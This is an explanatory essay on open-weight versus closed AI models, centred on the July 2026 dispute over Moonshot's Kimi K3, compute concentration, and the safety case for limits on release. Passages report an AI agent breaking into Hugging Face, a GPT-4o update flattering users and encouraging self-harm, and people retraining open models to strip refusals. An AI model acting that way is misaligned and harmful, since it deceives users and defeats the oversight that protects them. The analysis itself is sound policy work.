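# Open AI models, frontier companies and who controls the future of AI

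## Open-weight models and the dispute over who decides their rules

A trained AI model, such as those used in ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output comes close to what the developer wants. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and everyone else needs access through someone who has both.

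The strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closed, meaning that the companies sell access to them but keep the weights on machines they control. Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Nvidia in the United States release at least some open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and modify. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier company trains such models.

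Some frontier companies, Anthropic most insistently, want governments to set safety rules for both open-weight and closed models. Their critics reply that such rules would leave a handful of companies in control of the technology. The dispute reached a critical point in July 2026, when a Chinese company announced that it would give away a model not far behind the best American ones.

### What a holder of the weights can do

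A customer of a closed model sends every request to machines that the developer controls or has approved. The developer sets the price, decides what the model should refuse to do, and can alter or retire the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights is not subject to any of this. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, lists the practical gains in its statement *Openness Made All of This Possible*: holders of the weights can keep their data on their own machines, stick to one version, inspect the model's behaviour, fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose) and run it without an internet connection.

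Two events in the summer of 2026 show how holding a copy of a model differs from being a customer of the company that runs it. After the White House flagged a security vulnerability, export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Businesses that had built on them could wait or switch, but nobody can take a downloaded model offline in that way. In July, an AI agent linked to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers publish open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the break-in with closed models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the work. The Indian Express reported that they finished it with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own infrastructure. That account comes from Hugging Face, whose business rests on open models, but it is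 still a fair example of the advantage of holding a copy.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, see what people do with them, or stop others from training the model to stop refusing requests.

How much of this freedom an ordinary user gets depends on hardware. Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the July dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. For running it, however, Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computing. Most people who use K3 will therefore rent it from a company that has such a cluster. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, on the day the weights came out. Most of them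 charged the same as Moonshot. These users therefore gain a choice of sellers, though not much of a saving on that first day, while organisations with serious computing equipment can run the model themselves.

### Open weights and open source

Journalists and politicians often call open-weight models "open source", as the broadcaster CNA did in its report on the main industry letter of July, but the terms are not equivalent. Source code is text that programmers write and can read, so a person who has it can see how a program works and rebuild it. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, and rebuilding the model would require the training data and training code, which developers of open-weight models often keep to themselves. The weights are closer to a finished program that is unusually easy to modify.

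Licences add a second difference. The Open Source Initiative's definition for AI asks for the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. K3's licence comes close to this but adds conditions. The licence, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the model's download page, gives anyone free permission to use, change and sell the model. But a company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use.

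The revenue test counts the whole corporate group, so it applies to every large cloud company that might want to host the model. Moonshot has no say over who runs K3 in private, but it keeps some control over who makes money from hosting it. Few participants in the July dispute were as careful with their terms as Moonshot, which Willison credits with consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source" in its own materials.

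### How the dispute reached July 2026

The arguments are older than K3. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Critics accused OpenAI, the market leader, of trying to protect its position from competitors. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harm. Opponents including Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers could not be responsible for what others did with published weights. OpenAI also opposed the bill, but Anthropic judged after amendments that its benefits were likely to outweigh its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

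The dispute has widened to include Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that during 2025 the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. Officials also discussed a security advisory and an executive order on American companies that host Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reported that objections within the administration about the effect on the market stalled these plans.

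Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. The company wrote that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience". The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that K3 beat both on coding tests. British and American government testers released a joint evaluation on 23 July that found its hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). These findings are compatible, because a model can be near the front in one skill and well behind in another. For the people who worried about American business, K3's low price mattered as much as its scores.

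K3 was not an open-weight model until 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. Until then, Moonshot sold access through its own apps and servers, as closed developers do. Most of the lobbying described below took place before anyone outside the company could download the weights.

By 20 July officials had revived the plans of 2025. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. A White House official dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation" and said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket one. That denial did not rule out the narrower measures, and a rule that kept K3 off American clouds would have come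 close to a ban for any firm without its own cluster. Beijing was apparently considering limits too, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described possible export restrictions that would cover open weights.

The startups moved first, through a new lobby group called the Little Tech Association, which wrote to President Trump, Lutnick and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 22 July. The Next Web reported that nearly 200 companies backed the appeal, while The Indian Express reported over 200. They included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes their request for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". They also asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad prohibitions. Suhail Doshi, a founder and member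 of the association, said a ban would be "great for Anthropic".

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) followed two days later, on 24 July, with much more prominent signatories. Twenty-five companies and groups signed at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Dell, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. They asked policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also argued that openness can make AI safer. The letter does not mention China, though K3 plainly prompted it.

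OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were all missing on the first day. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The total kept growing, which is why published figures disagree:

| Date (2026) | Signatories | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | the letter itself |
| 28 July | more than 50 | eWeek |
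| 2 August | 235 | Willison |
| 3 August | more than 270 | Microsoft |

The figure for 28 July comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). The count of 235 comes from Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), which he adapted from an earlier newsletter, so the count may have been slightly out of date when he published the post. The last total comes from the letter's page, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which shows that Amazon and SpaceX have joined the list but Anthropic has not.

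The late signatures have limited significance because the letter commits nobody to publishing weights. Google and OpenAI could sign it while continuing to sell closed models. The early signatories had interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, and CNA reported that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir had already argued publicly that open models inside customers' own data centres would help control AI costs.

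Anthropic's absence led critics, including David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July, the day K3's weights came out. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models are a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He backed chip export controls, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

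The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Amodei denied wanting a ban, while the signatories had warned against restrictions, which is a broader term. Compulsory testing before release does not ban open weights as a category, but if failing the test has consequences, some weights will stay unpublished. The companies disagree about whether that counts as a "premature restriction", and the signatories neither accept nor reject compulsory testing in their letter of 24 July.

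The administration backed off after the protests, at least for a while, but pressure from the other direction continued. In *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), dated 30 July and published by his office, Arkansas Republican Senator Tom Cotton voiced alarm at American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. The White House's AI framework, a scheme of voluntary cooperation with developers, left out open models. As Axios observed on 5 August in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), this shifted attention to what the White House would do separately about Chinese open models.

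### Three questions that the dispute mixes

Much of the July argument conflated separate questions. A person can believe that publishing a powerful model's weights is dangerous and still expect the resulting rules to favour the largest companies. Someone else might think the danger is small but want a public regulator anyway, because they don't think private companies should make that judgment.

Amodei holds that open release potentially carries more risk than closed access, because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can recall the weights. He wants each model tested to determine its risk. The signatories of 24 July acknowledge "real and distinct risks" but think openness may do more for safety than secrecy does. The Open Source Initiative says the research it has cited found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones.

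The Little Tech Association and the Open Source Initiative say that rules on open release would entrench the leading companies. Sacks and the former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who warned of a monopoly for the leading American companies, say the same about a ban. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but he argues that testing is different because less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt.

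Anthropic wants a government regulator, modelled on the agency that certifies aircraft, to screen advanced models before release. From outside the industry, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) also supports government rules, proposing that any model, Chinese or American, might have to pass safety assessments to enter the market. The White House framework relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, and the signatories of 24 July mostly want government to invest and otherwise hold back. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August Amodei said it was a false choice between regulatory capture (regulation that comes to serve the industry it regulates) and the widest possible release. Sacks replied in Fortune (2026) two days later that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

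## How the cost of computing concentrates AI development

In his August defence of regulation, Amodei wrote on X that AI is "structurally" a technology that concentrates power because of the scaling laws, which link a model's performance to the resources used to train it. If he is right, AI would concentrate power even without regulation. He granted that open weights "do help some", but thought they mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) adds that he distinguished his claim from a prediction that only one or a few companies would survive.

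If Amodei is right, blocking safety rules would not prevent a small group from controlling AI. He also has a stake in this being true, because the less open weights achieve by themselves, the stronger the case for the rules Anthropic wants.

### What more compute buys

The scaling law he had in mind dates from his time at OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper with Amodei among its ten authors, trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts the next word or word fragment in text, so lower is better. When the team had plenty of data and chose the best model size for each compute budget, loss followed a simple curve:

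L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the developer splits text into fragments. Because the exponent is small, even a modest cut in the loss takes much more compute. The loss falls by 10% when (old C / new C)^0.05 equals 0.9. Raising both sides to the 20th power gives a ratio of about 0.12, so the new training run needs about 8.2 times as much compute. Another 10% cut multiplies the compute by 8.2 again, to about 68 times the original.

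Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues reported, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up with a loss only about 12% higher. Only the richest developers can keep multiplying their budgets, but for the law to concentrate power, small differences in loss have to produce large differences in what a model can do or what customers will pay for it. The equation doesn't cover either. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that the trend must flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it in their data.

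Later research revised the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into bigger models, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about five times larger on about twice the data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, or roughly three times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and clearly outperformed Gopher. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other teams have also found that size and data should grow roughly in step, though the best ratio depends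 on the quality of the data.

A smaller model is also cheaper to run, and developers have since gone well past the Chinchilla ratio. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that recent open-weight models are trained on 20 times more data per weight than that 2022 ratio. This takes more training compute than is needed to reach a given loss, but it makes every later request cheaper.

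The law also describes one set of methods, and methods improve. In Epoch AI's table of models, GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as much, and scored higher on Epoch's index of general ability. Five months after GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it using perhaps a tenth of the compute, although Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. The cost of reaching a given level of ability therefore falls quickly, and it is most expensive for the developer that gets there first.

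### High fixed costs and cheap copies

Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many customers the model attracts. Copying the trained model costs almost nothing. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, a firm with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a rival with the same costs and one million customers has to recover $1,000 from each. The larger firm can charge less and still have more left over for its next model.

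Price competition makes this worse for the smaller firm. If two companies sell models that customers regard as interchangeable, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price barely covers the cost of answering requests, and neither recovers its development costs. Such a market supports only as many developers as its profit margins can pay for, so it can end up with only a few even without regulation.

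AI differs from ordinary software in that every answer also uses compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving customers. The compute needed to serve customers grows with use, which limits the advantage of size. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If its 2025 spending was split the same way as its compute, research and training cost something like $8 billion that year, far more than a startup or a university could raise.

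Followers don't have to spend that much. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and a company that knows which experiments worked can skip many of the failures. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a repeating cycle in which one frontier company makes an advance and the others work out how it was done and copy it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", despite all their users (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*).

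### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Four companies expect their capital spending in 2026 to total $720–740 billion, according to the latest guidance compiled by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In January, their guidance totaled a little over $640 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. These figures cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate the spending on AI.

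Big technology companies may not be able to sustain their spending on AI. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that they are issuing record debt and selling shares to pay for the build-out. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in late October after its advertising growth slowed.

Ownership of AI chips was already concentrated before this year's spending. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Google owned the most, thanks to chips of its own design. Chinese companies owned just over 5% in total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The underlying data miss some chips, and Epoch converts different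 types into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip using rated speeds, which only roughly match actual performance.

The companies that own the chips are not always the ones that train frontier models. Epoch's estimates of use, as opposed to ownership, look like this:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
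| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | rented, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | its parent company |

OpenAI's data-centre capacity has roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Even so, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI accounts for 10–15% of the world's AI compute, and that all five developers together probably account for less than half. The author expects the top developers' compute to keep growing faster than the world's during 2026.

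Amodei described the holders of the most compute as roughly the frontier companies, "plus maybe hardware providers". That description fits Google and Meta, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. It also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own a great deal of hardware and rent it to others. If open weights do move power to the owners of chips, much of it goes to the companies that rent hardware to Anthropic.

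### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models can weaken the frontier companies' control only if they are good enough to replace closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch measured the gap back to the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's top open-weight model.

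This is a generous test, because an open model counts as having caught up even if it wins in only 5% of statistical re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points (with a 90% interval of 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

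*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking skills. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for most of 2025. But AISI warned that its result does not show how models compare on other skills, and that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

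Later evidence supports that caution. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American evaluation that placed it well behind the frontier in hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI used the newer GLM-5.3 to put the cyber lag at 6–7 months. Epoch's test differs from AISI's, so the result doesn't show that the gap widened again, but it gives no sign of further narrowing.

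For general ability, most other estimates also fall between four and six months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In September, Mozilla, which signed the July letter in favour of open models, estimated just over four months. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but only five or six to match the leading models of late 2025. They also caution readers about all such scores, noting that K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

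Only a few closed developers offer the best models available today, but customers who can wait half a year have a wider choice of suppliers.

### What open weights do to prices and usage

A developer that publishes its model's weights no longer has sole control over the price of access. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that cloud giants and specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks can all serve the same model, and that their competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Hosts can charge this little because they have no training costs to recover. Prices take time to fall, however. When Moonshot's K3 launched, most hosts matched Moonshot's own price on the first day.

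At the developers' advertised prices, one long hacking run in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost per completed task is a fairer comparison, because a cheap model may need more attempts or longer answers. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are both open-weight models, so openness alone cannot explain why DeepSeek is so much cheaper. The model's design and size and the developer's pricing strategy also matter.

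A congressional report of November 2026 on American companies' use of Chinese models found that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token (a fragment of text, the unit by which sellers bill), according to Uren (2026) in the law and security publication Lawfare. This maximum applies only to models that customers reach through someone else's servers. The report gives no figure for what it costs a company to run an open-weight model on its own machines, where idle chips can easily cancel the savings.

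Low prices have attracted users. The main public source of usage data is the marketplace OpenRouter. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of its tokens in late 2024 and almost 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, Chinese developers had over 45% of weekly volume. In August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the congressional report.

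OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around between models, so they are probably keener on cheap ones than the average business. Its data excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run open models themselves, which is why the congressional report warned that router figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the whole market, but one provider's volume suggests its scale is large. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks alone was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's developer service was handling at the end of March.

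Token share is also a poor measure of spending. If every open-weight token cost a thirtieth as much as a closed one, open models with 60% of tokens would receive less than 5% of spending. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025, while open models were only months behind. Many customers evidently pay a large premium for a modest lead, or for the products built around the model. This is the best evidence for the missing step in Amodei's argument, that a small advantage in performance can bring a large commercial one.

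### Who controls training, hosting and use

Whether publishing a model's weights merely shifts power to the owners of chips depends on the kind of power. One kind is deciding which models to train, another is running them on servers, and a third is deciding what they do for a particular user. The developer of a closed model has the final say over all three, but publishing the weights affects each differently.

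Amodei's claim is strongest for training. A published model gives outsiders the result of a training run but not the chips or money for the next one. Many outsiders modify the models they receive. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, and the Manhattan Institute counts more than 151,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. But all of these start from a base model that someone else chose to train and paid for.

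A large stock of chips is not strictly necessary to come close to the frontier. Anthropic argued in July that, because of the scaling laws, limited access to chips caps what Chinese developers can build. Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. American officials say they have done so partly by distilling American models. They have not taken the overall lead, so the record is more consistent with chip access limiting who can be first than with it limiting who can come close.

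He is about half right about hosting. Anyone who serves a model the size of K3 to the public needs a large cluster, and the five biggest owners of chips are well placed to provide it. But a host that competes with others offering the same model has much less power than a company that is the model's only seller. If one host raises its price or drops the model, customers can switch to another that runs the same weights. Owners of chips could still gain a great deal if computing capacity ran short, because customers would struggle to switch when every host was full.

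The claim does not hold for using models. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on rented chips has the same freedom over it as anyone else who holds the weights, without owning any more compute. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Hardware is hardly an obstacle for smaller models. Epoch found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Someone with a good gaming computer could therefore run a model about as capable as the previous year's best without anyone's permission, which spreads dangerous uses as well as useful ones.

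### Who pays for the next open model

Access to open models depends on somebody continuing to train them and give them away, and competition between hosts makes that hard to finance. If the price of access falls to the cost of computing, the developer earns nothing to cover the cost of training. Open release therefore relies on funders with some other reason to pay. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run models. Moonshot tries to recover some money from large hosts through its licence, and the Manhattan Institute attributes part of China's position to state subsidies.

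Such reasons can change. Meta was the leading publisher of open weights in 2023 and 2024 with its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way. Neither company has abandoned open weights, but each has shown that it can keep a strong model to itself. Manhattan Institute describes American open releases as voluntary and one-off, which leaves developers unable to plan around the next one. If Beijing restricts exports, the supply of Chinese models could become similarly unpredictable.

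If a funder stopped supporting an open model, its users would keep the weights they had but get no new version, and within a year or so their model would be well behind the closed ones. To make funding more dependable, the congressional report proposes a national programme that would give American developers of open-weight models public computing resources and make the federal government a guaranteed customer.

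## The safety argument for limits on open release

The congressional report's proposal to publicly fund American open models is a good idea only if publishing their weights is safe enough. The argument against publishing some models' weights is that nobody can recall them afterward or see everything people do with them, and that skilled users can remove the safeguards. So if a model could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, its developer should keep the weights private, and a government has a reason to insist on it.

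### What a developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing a model, but people who already have the files can keep using them and pass them on.

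A company that runs its own model can also watch for misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts and reported them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Moonshot could not do the same for someone who runs K3 on private hardware.

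Hosting companies could fill part of this gap. Kapoor and colleagues note that these companies know which models they run and might cooperate with developers on monitoring. This matters for a model as large as K3, which most users have to rent from a host. But a government or a criminal group with its own cluster would escape such monitoring, and so would anyone using a model small enough to run on a home computer.

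Developers usually safeguard a model with filters that check requests and answers, and with training that teaches the model to refuse. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and can undo the refusals with further training. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Some of the clearest harm so far comes from modified open-weight image generators, which have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

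A test of a closed model shows why filters outside the model matter. In October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early version that, with the outside filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused every request. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout. The developer of an open-weight model could make the same correction before release, but it would have no outside filter to block requests the model wrongly accepted, and it could not fix copies that people had already downloaded.

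### Why everything depends on how dangerous the model is

Few people dispute these facts. Kapoor and 24 colleagues, including people from Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, write that open models are distinctive partly because access can't be withdrawn and use is hard to monitor. But this is also true of harmless models, which nobody needs to recall, so the argument for limits depends on the claim that a particular model is dangerous enough to justify them.

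Because a developer can't reverse an open release but can publish a delayed model later, there is still good reason to ask for more evidence of safety before an open release than before a closed one. However, a delay also leaves researchers and businesses without the model, and it protects nobody if another developer publishes an equally capable one in the meantime.

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. A model that only repeats instructions anyone could find online in a minute has a marginal risk close to zero, however alarming the instructions are. The researchers looked at seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured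 marginal risk, which leaves open whether it was low.

The US government reached a similar view in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published it that July. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

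Within a year the developers of closed models had become more worried about their own products. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Since open models trail closed ones by months, the NTIA's conclusion would probably need revisiting soon. The US government has still not restricted open weights in general, but it now tests some open-weight models. CAISI and AISI published their joint evaluation of K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, though no American or British rule made the release depend on the result.

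### Applying the marginal-risk test to Kimi K3

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. An assessor specifies the threat, analyses the risk and then the defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of the risk that the release adds, considers how hard it is to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties.

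Suppose an intruder has broken into a small company's network and wants an AI agent to carry out the rest of the attack. Without K3, the intruder could do the work by hand, try to get around the safeguards on a closed model, or run an older open model such as GLM-5.2. The company might have security software and someone who reads its alerts, or neither.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a rough idea of what K3 adds. On a simulated 32-step network attack that AISI had earlier used to test GLM-5.2, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it access.

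K3 did worse at building exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The testers gave it 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than the open models Irregular had tested before, but had no verified success on a harder set of challenges.

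Most weak networks are weak because their owners have not taken ordinary precautions, so defenders know what to do about the added risk, although it can take years for every small company to do it. The evidence also has large gaps. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate between less than 1% and about 45%. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders, doesn't penalise an attacker for setting off alerts and contains a deliberate path to the goal. But the testers used K3 as released, and a determined attacker could train it further.

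K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Yet *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report for a family of rival open models, gives K3 a score of 0.975 out of 1 for safety in long conversations. The two results are compatible because a model can refuse harmful requests in a chat and still attack a network when it works as an agent. A good refusal score is also poor evidence about open models in general, because it measures the version the developer released, which others can modify.

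On this evidence, K3 makes attacks on poorly defended networks somewhat easier than the previous open models did. Moonshot can't use the framework alone to decide whether that was reason enough to keep the weights private, because the answer also depends on how much good the release does and how much added risk the public should accept. The companies in the July dispute disagree about both.

### How much AI helps with biological weapons

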